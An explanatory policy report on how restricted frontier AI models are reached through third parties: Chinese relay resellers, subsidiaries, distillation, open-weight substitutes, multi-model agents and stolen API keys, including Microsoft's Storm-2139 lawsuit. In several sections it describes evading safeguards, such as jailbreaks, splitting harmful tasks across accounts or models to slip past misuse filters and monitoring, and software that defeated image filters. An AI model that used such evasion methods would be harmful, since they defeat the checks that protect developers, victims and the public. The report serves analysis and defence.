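# How Restricted AI Capabilities Are Obtained Through Third Parties, and What Rules Can Do About It

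## What use restrictions cover and where third parties come in

A use restriction is any limit that an AI developer or a government sets on who may use a model, from where, or for what. The limits that matter most apply to frontier models, the most capable ones available. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI give customers access to these models without handing them over. Customers send text and get text back through an app or an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a model someone else runs. The developer therefore keeps some control after the sale and can block a request, close an account or quickly withdraw a model.

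That control is incomplete because other businesses, some with the developer's permission and some without, often supply the model's answers to users. Anyone the developer turns away can go to one of them instead. A company might buy access from a reseller, borrow it from a contractor, or settle for another model that does the job well enough.

### Limits on who, on what and on how much

Some restrictions depend on the customer's country, ownership or identity. Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China, but Chinese companies kept using them through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore extended the ban to organisations controlled by owners from unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered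 in those regions.

Governments can also set such limits. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models only days old. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Legal commentators cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) called this the first use of export controls on access to a running model, rather than on chips or model weights. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The government let trusted American organisations back onto Mythos 5 first, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 at the end of the month, as Fortune (2026) reported.

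Other restrictions concern the content of a request, whoever sends it. They consist of a usage policy that the customer accepts by contract, training that makes the model refuse certain requests, and misuse filters, which are separate programs that scan traffic and block or flag parts of it. OpenAI, for example, forbids "cyber abuse", meaning attacks on the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. The ban also covers dual-use work, which serves both attack and defence, if it is done with malicious intent or without authorisation. The authorisation condition is hard to enforce because the text of a request to find flaws in a program rarely shows whether the program's owner agreed.

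Developers have tried to get past this difficulty with trusted access programmes, which restrict the level of capability by opening sensitive capabilities only to vetted users. OpenAI runs one for cybersecurity, called Daybreak. At the end of November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra kept its standard safeguards for members of the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. At that time, it refused fewer requests only for members of Daybreak Red, which individuals cannot apply to join. A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, required separate approval in addition to Red membership. OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity and intended use, and individuals who want trusted access must pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

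Anthropic's two models from the June episode fit the same pattern. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards, according to Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Whether someone gets the public product or the restricted one can therefore depend only on which account sends the request, so anyone who can send requests through an approved account can use the restricted one.

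### What the developer sees

A developer usually sees only its immediate customer, and only part of what that customer does. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) examines how to trace AI agents, software that uses a model to carry out tasks in several steps. It describes a developer's log as containing the input and output of each call, the time, a session identifier and the account. The developer does not see the agent's tools, the software around the model, or what the agent does in the outside world. The name on an account also does not prove who is using it.

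Many companies instead buy through a cloud marketplace, where the developer may see even less. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. Once a developer delivers a model, AWS copies it into accounts that its Bedrock team runs. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer cannot enter those accounts, so it cannot see the logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers.

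A contract can give a developer access to data from customers who use its models through a cloud provider, and for a few days in June 2026 one did. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days, with human review. Anthropic wanted the data to catch new attacks on its safeguards. Some customers objected that they had chosen Bedrock precisely because Anthropic did not see their data there, and one German user called the change a deal breaker.

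AWS has since replaced the arrangement. Under the rules in its *Data retention* and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, its staff may review what automatic filters flag, and Anthropic receives none of it. Some large customers are exempt even from that until the end of 2026. Who sees the traffic seems to depend more on negotiation than on technology. AWS's view is also limited. AWS holds each customer responsible for what that customer's users send, and it emails the address on the account when it suspects a violation.

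A gateway, a service that offers many developers' models through one interface, adds another intermediary between the user and the developer. If users bring their own API keys (the credentials that tie a request to an account), the developer still sees each user's account. If the gateway uses its own key, the developer sees the gateway's account instead. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the source of the key as one of several criteria for telling documented channels from "shadow APIs", its term for services that sell access on their own credentials and do not disclose where a request goes.

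The next link in the chain is the application, such as a coding assistant or a customer-service bot. Its maker holds the account, and the developer sees the end users only as text in a prompt, to which the maker usually adds its own instructions. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias in such instructions, points out that each organisation in the chain can see only its own additions. It connects this to the older idea of an "accountability horizon", beyond which an actor cannot see the rest of its supply chain. Responsibility tends to stop at about the same place, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes actors who answer only for the components they control directly and may ignore harm elsewhere.

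After the June directive, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their own coding tools, automated workflows and contractors' accounts for anything that could call the suspended models on a foreign national's behalf. Anthropic probably could not have done that search itself, because those systems are on the customer's side of the API.

### What a third party can supply

The ways around a restriction differ in what the third party supplies, which determines whether the developer has any record of the request.

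| What the third party supplies | Typical supplier | Which model answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same model under another name | A relay service: an unauthorised reseller that passes requests through accounts it controls | The restricted model, if the seller is honest |
| A legitimate customer's access | A subsidiary, a contractor or an approved organisation | The restricted model |
| A copy | A lab that used distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one | An imitation |
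| A different model | The publisher of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run | An unrelated model |
| A combination of models | The maker of an agent that calls several models | Several, perhaps including the restricted one |

A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that a model produces what its safeguards should block. It differs from all of these because it needs no third party. The user deals with the restricted model directly, often from a valid account. Jailbreaking defeats limits on what a model may do but doesn't affect limits on who may use it. In the June directive, the government confused the two kinds of limit. By Anthropic's account, the government was worried about a possible jailbreak of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, but the directive restricted access by nationality, which as written would have left the jailbreak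 open to any American.

Ostrel, a hypothetical payments company, has its headquarters in a region where the developer of a frontier model does not sell. Ostrel wants to use the model to find the flaws in a card terminal's software and confirm that an attacker could exploit them. The developer allows such work only within a trusted access programme. Ostrel applies in its own name, and the developer rejects the application because of the company's ownership.

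Suppose Ostrel then pays a relay service. Such sellers are not hard to find. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of one Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude. The request reaches the developer from an account in someone else's name, so the ownership test doesn't catch Ostrel. But the filters still run, and on an ordinary account the model should refuse the sensitive half of the job, so Ostrel gets the full answer only if the relay has obtained an approved account.

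The developer could notice, but it is unlikely to do so from this one request. It has to look for patterns across accounts, such as the shared payment methods and coordinated timing that Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports from one campaign. A relay can obscure such patterns by mixing many customers' traffic. Ostrel, meanwhile, cannot be sure which model answered. Zhang and colleagues found signs that some shadow APIs substitute a different model for the one they advertise.

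Ostrel could also turn to a company that already has access. If that company is Ostrel's own foreign subsidiary, the ownership test applies on paper but fails in practice when the developer doesn't know who owns the subsidiary. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) cites mid-2026 press reports that Ant Group and ByteDance reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. If the company is instead an independent security contractor in the trusted access programme, the ownership test doesn't block it, and Ostrel gets round both the limit on who can have access and the limit on capability. OpenAI's rules for Daybreak forbid resale, proxying and downstream access for third parties, but the contractor may be the only party besides Ostrel that knows of the breach. The developer can't easily spot it from the traffic, because the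 contractor is a security firm doing security work.

In the case of a copy, another lab has trained its own model on the restricted model's answers, and Ostrel sends its request to that model. The restrictions have already failed by then, because the original developer's accounts, filters and vetting don't apply to the copy. The developer could only have detected the problem during the copying. Anthropic argues that such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which is plausible, though Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses. The copy may well be weaker than the original at the task Ostrel has in mind.

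If Ostrel downloads an open-weight model from an unrelated developer, no restriction fails, because none applied, and the first developer has nothing to notice. A compute provider, a company that rents out computing power, might see an unfamiliar customer running a large model, but only if Ostrel rents hardware from it. Some countries reason as Ostrel does. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites analysts who describe states treating Chinese open-weight releases as insurance against an American cut-off. The same analysts warn that this insurance depends on Beijing remaining willing to allow the releases.

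The last possibility is an agent service that divides the work among several models. The developer sees the agent's maker, not Ostrel, so the ownership test fails much as it does with a relay. The filters can fail too, because each model receives only a piece of the job, which may look harmless. The agent's maker could reconstruct the whole job, or two developers could by comparing logs. Attackers have already combined models from different companies. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies.

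### Three different harms

How much third-party access matters depends on the harm being considered, and discussions of it often conflate three different harms.

The mildest case is a breach of a commercial term. A graduate student in a barred region who buys cheap access from a relay to finish a paper is helping to break the developer's ban on resale, but is perhaps doing nothing worse. Zhang and colleagues, who traced shadow APIs through published research, do not treat using them as misconduct in itself, given the prices and regional blocks that researchers face.

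The loss of a national security advantage depends on who gains and how much, and very little on the content of any single request. Anthropic defends its ownership test by arguing that authoritarian governments can compel companies to share data or work with intelligence services, and that such companies can use Claude to speed up their own AI development. Millions of individually harmless coding questions might together erode that advantage.

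Dangerous use by a malicious person is nearly the opposite case. A single answer may be enough, the person's nationality does not matter, and a domestic customer with a valid account needs no third party. The harms can coincide. Chocron and colleagues mention a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code to spy on roughly thirty targets, which is both a security loss and a dangerous use.

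Some of the confusion comes from institutions describing several problems together. *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in the catalogue of attack techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE, lists copying models, generating commands for cyberattacks and writing phishing messages as uses of the same resold access. Anthropic's account of distillation moves from violated terms to bioweapons to export controls. Each step may be sound, but a count of fraudulent accounts, though good evidence that terms were broken, is weak evidence about weapons.

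Ostrel's request could cause any of the three. If the terminal is Ostrel's own product and it only wants to repair the flaws, the developer has little to complain about except the breach of contract. Ostrel might instead pass the flaws to its government's intelligence service, or an employee might use them to steal card numbers. If the developer keeps a log, the logged text would be identical in each case.

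## Resale through relay services

The operator of a relay service collects many accounts with a company such as Anthropic, runs a server in a country where that company does business, and charges people elsewhere to send requests through that server. Chinese developers call these businesses transfer stations. Most of what outsiders know about the trade concerns China, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic officially serves users.

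### How a relay works

A customer pays in yuan, usually through WeChat or Alipay, and receives a key. The relay issues this key itself, so the developer's systems don't recognize it. The customer's software sends each request to the relay, whose server picks an account from the pool, forwards the request through that account and returns the answer. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers who advertise openly and use accounts registered abroad.

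*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the trade. Qian points out that a relay does much the same technical job as a legitimate gateway. But the gateway has agreements with the developers and charges roughly their standard prices, while the relay exists to get around the developers' rules.

A relay also depends on other businesses. Some supply accounts, some of them stolen, and others supply what new accounts need to pass the developer's sign-up checks. Smaller resellers buy access from the relay in bulk and sell it to individuals. Qian found that almost nobody runs the whole chain and most participants handle one or two steps. This makes the trade hard to shut down. A developer can ban every account a relay holds, but the account suppliers and customers remain, and she estimates that a new relay can be running within hours. The Korean columnist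 안 (2026), in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, describes a separate line of business that replaces banned accounts within a day.

The developer sees only the pooled account and the internet address of the relay's server, so it cannot tell who or where the user is.

Relays make it harder for the developer to work out the purpose of a request. The model still runs on hardware that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and misuse filters still scan the prompts, so Qian overstates the relay operator's role in writing that it controls inference, meaning the running of the model, for these users. But the developer loses the context of each request. Suppose Ostrel, the hypothetical payments company, sends forty questions about its card terminal in one afternoon. The relay may spread them over a dozen accounts, each of which also carries a student's homework and another customer's unfinished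 web shop. The developer can't easily put the forty questions back together, and an account's history reveals little when the account has no single user.

One tool developers have for this problem is Anthropic's Clio, which looks for patterns across accounts and conversations. Anthropic once used it to find a network of automated accounts that produced search-engine spam with similar prompts. Spam is repetitive, but Qian argues that the pattern is far fainter when someone deliberately splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and sends them through different accounts. Relays also spread their traffic over several cloud platforms, according to MITRE, so one company's logs may hold only part of it.

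### Who buys, and why

Qian describes relay customers as university professors and students, tech workers, independent developers and hobbyists. Companies also route internal work through relays, and some app makers build relays into their products, whose users may not know a relay is involved. She drew these profiles from informal conversations, so they don't show how common each type of customer is.

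AI labs also buy access to collect training data, according to a joint advisory by the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). An April White House memo had similarly accused Chinese labs of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Qian thinks this misreads the trade, and that the labs are a handful of customers in a much larger market that was already serving everyone else.

There is stronger evidence about academic researchers. Zhang and colleagues searched the code published with papers accepted at two large AI conferences in 2024. They found 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 of which called at least one shadow API. They then searched public code for the addresses of those shadow APIs, adding new services as they found them, until the search turned up no more. In total, they identified 17 services and 187 papers that used them. Peer-reviewed conferences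 and journals had accepted 116 of the papers. Most of the researchers who wrote them worked in places such as China where access is restricted. They presumably saw little need to hide their use of relays, since they left the addresses in their published code.

The obvious reasons to buy from a relay service are the regional ban and the difficulty of paying an American company without a foreign card. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, adds that Chinese developers still prefer American models for coding, despite the progress of domestic ones.

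Price may matter to buyers as much as regional access. Developers bill API customers by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. Qian found that relays usually charge one yuan for tokens that officially cost one dollar, a discount of roughly 85%, and that some charge even less. The software developer Willison (2026) put cheap tokens ahead of regional access in his list of what buyers want. If he is right, ending the regional bans would shrink the market but not eliminate it, because no official seller could match those prices.

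Relays can charge so little partly because of how developers price their own products. The pools draw on free trial credits, education discounts, unused quotas and flat-rate subscriptions. A subscription costs far less than the same amount of use through the API, and a relay can divide it among many people. Some accounts also come from stolen payment cards, though Qian could not tell how many. Willison describes relays that send requests through an unrelated company's badly protected support chatbot, so that company pays for them. He says this has made him more cautious about putting his own AI applications on the public internet.

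These savings don't fully explain the lowest prices. Chinese developers use the phrase "one fish, three meals" to describe how a relay profits three times, by selling access, secretly serving a cheaper model than the one it sold, and selling records of what its customers asked.

### How large the trade is

Nobody has a reliable count of resellers. The Information's October investigation, as 안 summarises it, put the number between thousands and tens of thousands.

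*80,000 relay servers help users in China...* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet infrastructure, confirmed 10,867 relays using eight days of internet scanning data, a count that later passed 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 host networks, and no hosting provider had more than about 11% of them. If a government had persuaded the largest host to remove all its relays, about 89% would have remained, and the removed relays could have moved to other hosts.

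The count of 80,000 relays may not match the number of businesses reselling access. Of the first 10,867 relays, all but 58 ran one of two related programs that anyone can download and use to serve either paying customers or just themselves and a few friends. Qian mentions Chinese developers who built their own relays to keep their data away from strangers, and some of the 80,000 are probably private too. A single business may also run many servers.

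Team Cymru probably also missed some relays. Eleven of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified ran on a different family of software, which can account for almost none of Team Cymru's first group. Sellers may have switched programs since that study ended in December 2025. But if Team Cymru recognised relays by their software, as its figures suggest, it would have missed services that ran on software it wasn't looking for.

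Team Cymru also examined traffic to one cluster of relays hosted with a few American providers. It found that more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong had connected to 304 of the relays. Over eight days in late August, those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. Seventeen relays sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic's API and received 1.4 gigabytes back, a ratio of 58 to 1.

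Markovic reports that this volume of uploads could fit automated, large-scale querying, but the researchers could not read the prompts or answers, so they could not confirm distillation or any other specific abuse. The high ratio of uploads to downloads fits ordinary programming at least as well as it fits a lab copying a model. A model keeps no memory between requests, so a coding tool sends the whole conversation again at every step, often with the contents of several files, and may get back only a few changed lines. Someone collecting answers as training data would want long answers, which would lower the ratio.

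The traffic to Anthropic was also tiny compared with the 14 terabytes that came in from China and Hong Kong. The rest may have gone to other developers, to cloud platforms that host the same models, or to further relays. Team Cymru has given the relays' addresses to the affected AI companies, which could probably answer some of these questions by comparing the addresses with their own logs.

Payments also provide evidence about relay services. *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), by Chainalysis, a company that sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, surveyed 100 relay services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency. Most of it was in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency. The paper also found that payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose above their normal level in the days after American companies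 released new models.

Chainalysis suggests that buyers were hurrying to get the new capabilities, but acknowledges that it cannot confirm the cause. Ordinary customers would also top up their accounts around a launch, out of curiosity. The finding covers only part of the trade, because blockchain tracing misses payments through WeChat and Alipay and therefore excludes the 60% of services that take no cryptocurrency.

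### What the customer actually gets

All these figures measure attempts to buy access to a restricted model. The best evidence on whether buyers got that access comes from the second half of the study by Zhang and colleagues.

The researchers picked three of their 17 services to test closely, choosing ones that were popular, publicly accessible and offered a broad range of models. They bought access to the same eight models on each service, for a total of 24 combinations: three models from OpenAI, three from Google and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Between September and December 2025, they put the same questions to each combination and to the model developer's official API.

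The researchers used fingerprinting to identify the model behind an answer. The tester asks a fixed set of questions that different models answer differently, then measures which known model the answers most resemble. In 11 of the 24 cases, or 46%, the closest match was not the model on the label. Three more matched the right model but were unusually far from the official version. When the researchers tried the method on servers they had set up themselves, it was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged a correctly labeled server 3% of the time. At that rate, about one of the 24 might be flagged by mistake, so error alone is very unlikely to explain all 11 mismatches.

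Reports of this result tend to treat all 11 as cheap fakes, and they weren't.

| Model sold | What the answers resembled | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which skips the step-by-step reasoning | 2 |
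| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek version | 1 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash, a newer model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, a larger model | 1 |

In four cases, the customer seems to have received a newer or larger model than the one advertised, but one of these services charged about seven times the official price for Gemini-2.0-flash while apparently serving its successor. The clearest swindle in the sample was a service that charged the full official price for GPT-5 and returned answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, which anyone can download.

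The study's best-known result comes from a medical exam, on which Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of the questions correctly through Google's own API but averaged 36.95% through the three services. Qian and 안 both cite this gap as evidence of swapped models, and both write that the researchers audited 17 services, when they tested three. A bigger problem with their interpretation is that Gemini-2.5-flash passed the fingerprint test on all three. As far as anyone can tell, customers got the right model, but it performed much worse than it did through Google's API.

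Zhang and colleagues guess that the services switched off or sharply cut the reasoning the model does before it answers, which would save money and leave the model's fingerprint intact. They add that shortened inputs or bad settings could also degrade a genuine model. The three services had nearly identical scores and agreed with the official API on nearly the same share of questions. A common supplier or a shared software default would explain that. The researchers could not establish the cause. The other two models they tested on medical and legal questions lost much less, so the collapse was not typical.

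The study found no relationship between a service's price and how far its accuracy fell short of the official results. On science and mathematics questions, one of the three services stayed within about 3 percentage points of those results on average, while another fell nearly 10 points short. A customer would have had no simple way to tell in advance which was more accurate.

The swaps also affect research on AI safety. When the researchers sent harmful requests disguised with known jailbreaks, the services' answers were sometimes more harmful than the official model's and sometimes less. A paper that reports a successful jailbreak through one of these services may therefore describe the wrong model.

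A second audit found a similar spread with a different method. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways, which they don't name. They didn't separate gateways authorised by the model developers from unauthorised ones, so their results aren't strictly about relays. Their tool, GateScope, assesses each answer separately. For each advertised model, it sends 55 questions five times and measures how many of the 275 answers appear to come from that model. Official APIs scored 96% to 98% on the four models the paper highlights, so a gateway doesn't need a perfect score to match them.

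Nine of the ten gateways offered GPT-5. Five scored 89% or more, and three scored below 50%, the lowest at 13%. Lin and colleagues also tested Claude, which Zhang and colleagues did not. Claude matters more here because so much of the relay trade is in it. On the six gateways that offered Claude Sonnet 4, between 58% and 97% of the answers matched. A middling score may mean that a gateway serves the real model for some requests and a substitute for others. A customer who tries the service a few times before paying could easily miss that.

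The same audit found that one gateway charged 62.8% more than its own published prices implied and another 7.6% more, while the other eight charged the prices they published. Seven of the ten gave no discount for cached text, which a model has recently processed and can reuse without processing it again. On the official API, nearly half the input qualified for that discount. Qian describes the same hidden cost at relays. Switching a customer between accounts tends to destroy the cache, so a low price per token can still produce a high bill.

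These audits show that a count of relay customers overstates how many people are using a restricted model, because some customers unknowingly get a small, unrestricted open-weight model instead. In the Zhang sample, seven of the 24 combinations delivered an older or weaker model than the customer had paid for. Four more passed the identity test but did far worse than the official version on at least one exam.

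Nobody knows how large the overstatement is. Zhang and colleagues decline to extend their findings even to the other 14 services they identified, let alone to 80,000 servers. The overstatement is probably smallest for the customers who matter most. Qian notes that users tend to notice a swap on complex tasks, when the output seems wrong. A team that relies on a frontier model for difficult engineering has a good chance of noticing and can move to another relay, while a student who wants an email polished may never notice. Relays also have less reason to cheat when they hold flat-rate subscriptions, since the real model costs them little extra until they reach the usage limit. For national security purposes, it would be unwise to discount the figures very heavily.

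### What buyers expose

A relay has to read a request to forward it, and it can keep a copy. For a coding tool, that copy may include source code, internal documents, the model's answers and an engineer's corrections. According to Markovic, the newest version of the program that most of Team Cymru's relays ran includes a feature for auditing prompts. An operator might use it for innocent reasons, such as blocking requests that would get an account banned, but it also makes reading customers' prompts routine.

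These records have a market value because AI labs want training data that shows real people solving real problems. Several Chinese developers have said publicly that resellers offer access to attract customers and make their profit from the logs. In May, Qian considered this plausible but unverified, because she could not establish that relays were selling logs systematically, or to whom. According to 안, Anthropic used a September threat report to accuse a Chinese AI company of buying stored conversations between relay users and Claude from a data broker and training on them. 안, who discloses that he is a business partner of another company accused in the report, does not dispute the allegation. However, it concerns only one case, and Anthropic has a strong interest in discouraging relays.

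Customers have little recourse if something goes wrong. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified, and only one service had a valid corporate registration in China. Four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. Qian reports that some Chinese developers also warn of fraud and blackmail by people who obtain the logs. A dishonest operator could also change the model's answers before passing them on, which would matter most to customers whose coding tools run the code they receive without asking.

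A single employee who uses a cheap key from a relay service can put their company's source code or customer data on a stranger's server, even if the company never chose to use the service.

### China's own action against relays

Chinese law requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment, and most relays do neither. When Qian wrote in May 2026, the authorities seemed content to ignore this, although she noted that a relay became riskier to run as it grew.

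On 8 June the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a warning about relays on its WeChat account. Jiang reports that the ministry accused some relays of operating without proper qualifications and of storing user data without adequate encryption, so that it could be leaked or sold. It also raised concerns about unauthorised transfers of data abroad. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* also lists swapped models among the complaints. The ministry acknowledged that legitimate relay platforms exist and advised developers to use authorised ones and protect their data. It did not tell anyone to avoid foreign models.

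Two weeks later, press coverage had become harsher. On 22 June, the state-run China News Service (中新网) published *AI中转站，面临整治“风暴”* (2026), with a headline about a coming "storm" of rectification, the usual official word for a clean-up campaign. Team Cymru was still finding thousands of relays in late summer, and The Information found sellers working from ordinary Beijing offices in October. Neither has a count from before June for comparison, so any campaign may have reduced the trade without ending it.

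In September the Chinese internet regulator investigated AI companies instead. According to press reports cited by 안, it questioned all seven firms that Anthropic had accused of distillation, then focused on two. Anthropic had alleged that those two secretly forwarded their users' requests to Claude, including police records and video from street cameras. The regulator had not decided on penalties when 안 wrote in October.

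안 believes Beijing tolerated distillation because it brought American capability into China, then changed its approach when it learned that sensitive Chinese data was flowing out. The June warning is consistent with this, since most of the ministry's complaints were about data. If 안 is right, American developers can expect only limited help from Chinese enforcement. A relay that registered, encrypted its logs and kept them in China might satisfy many of the ministry's requests, but it would still be selling Claude to people Anthropic refuses to serve. The prompts would also still have to leave China to reach the model.

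## Stolen accounts and criminal resale

Some of the accounts behind a relay service belong to companies that don't know their accounts are being used. Someone has copied the company's API key and is using it or selling access to it, and the developer bills the company for strangers' requests. Security firms call this LLMjacking or token jacking.

Identity checks can't catch the use of a stolen account because the account belongs to a real business that told the truth about its owners. A developer usually checks a customer's identity when the account opens and afterwards checks only the key, which works for whoever holds it. If Ostrel, the hypothetical payments company, buys requests from a thief who holds a Pennsylvania manufacturer's key, those requests will appear in the developer's records as the manufacturer's.

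Careful vetting for a trusted access programme can make members' keys more valuable to thieves. OpenAI requires members of its cybersecurity programme to sign in with hardware-backed passkeys, which stay on a physical device, so a thief cannot sign in with a stolen password alone. That requirement would not by itself protect an API key that a member's software uses later.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

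The best-documented case began in July 2024, when Microsoft's AI incident team found that someone was using a customer's key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The key gave access to Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E. According to Microsoft, the team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board.

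Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) gives the filing date as 19 December 2024. The fullest account is Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in February 2025, which consists of allegations rather than findings.

The group allegedly took keys from several Microsoft customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, but Microsoft has been inconsistent about how. In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Masada wrote for the company that the group had collected exposed credentials from public websites, which suggests that customers were careless. In the complaint, Microsoft says it does not know exactly how the group obtained all the keys. It alleges systematic theft and adds that at least one defendant had been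 active on a site that trades in breached data, so some of the victims may not have been careless.

The group sold access to the service through its own software, with instructions for making banned images. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users. An anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers described one resale service with more than 3,500 users. The sender was accusing others in the trade, so the number may be unreliable.

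The stolen keys let people use Azure OpenAI without meeting Microsoft's eligibility criteria, but the limits on content still applied. Filters checked prompts and outputs for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and another safeguard rewrote prompts, partly to control depictions of public figures. Microsoft alleges that the group's software tried to prevent this rewriting and helped users get past the filters, and that they made thousands of harmful images.

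Microsoft also monitored accounts for abuse, but its procedure was designed for cases where the customer was the abuser. Once staff confirmed a problem, they emailed the customer, who usually had a chance to explain before Microsoft suspended the account. If the account had been stolen, the customer might first learn of the theft from that email, and a suspension would punish the customer for the thief's abuse. Microsoft let some approved customers loosen the filters or turn off the monitoring. A thief with such a customer's key would presumably benefit from those exemptions, although Microsoft does not allege that this happened here.

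Some users seem to have wanted only access to the service. Three of the seven unnamed users in the amended complaint, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, did not appear to make anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. They may have wanted a cheaper service, or one they were not eligible for.

The court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*, Microsoft could redirect the site's traffic to its own investigators. It also got faster access to evidence and had evidence preserved at companies that hosted parts of the network.

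After the filings became public in January 2025, members of the group began to blame one another. Some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and others sent the lawyers tips. In February Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, but kept the right to bring them again.

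In March 2025 Microsoft referred the matter to the US Department of Justice, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol, according to its annual *Digital Defense Report* (Microsoft, 2025). Little seems to have followed in public. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a timeline with entries up to June 2026, says the seizure cut off the group's revenue but mentions no judgment or arrest. It does report arrests in Nigeria in one other Microsoft case and prison sentences in Egypt in another.

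### What investigators found in 2026

The trade did not depend on one group. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes victims with fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that some lost more than $100,000 in a day. The victims were in North America, South America and Asia Pacific, and included banks, retailers, technology companies and transport firms.

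Google's researchers also describe underground services that pool stolen keys and cloud credentials and resell access to the models. According to *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026), one charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a legitimate plan costs $100 to $250. The researchers believe the service can make money at that price only because it uses stolen keys. They linked the service to someone who made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

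If all those charges came from those calls, each call cost about $2, which suggests very long inputs or outputs. The seller would need almost 17,000 customers paying for a month to take in as much as this victim lost. Theft on this scale costs victims far more than it earns sellers, and a seller who pays nothing for tokens has no reason to limit their use.

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, connects stolen keys directly to the relay trade. It found that thieves feed keys into resale services within minutes of getting them, according to Smith's *AI Token Jacking*. Unit 42 also had a case with nearly $1 million in charges, possibly the same incident as Google's.

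These figures come from firms that victims call in an emergency, so they probably overrepresent very large bills. A thief who spends $30 a day on a large company's account may never appear in such a report. The evidence about who is most at risk is even weaker. Tredger quotes an engineer at the security firm ESET who calls large South African telecoms companies and banks primary targets but concedes that there is little data from South Africa. None of the regions in Google's cases was in Africa.

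### Who pays

When an account is stolen, the provider usually bills the customer first for the thief's use. Unit 42 notes that many providers charge at the end of a billing cycle and set no limit on the tokens an account can use, because a limit might interrupt a customer's work. A victim may not notice the theft until the thief has used an enormous number of tokens.

The contract and the provider's goodwill determine whether the customer ultimately has to pay. Microsoft's customer agreement makes the customer responsible for controlling its users' access and for any use that breaks the agreement. It is arguable whether a thief counts as one of those users. In its lawsuit, Microsoft alleges that the group drained balances that customers had paid for, but it seeks damages only for itself, and the customers are not parties to the case.

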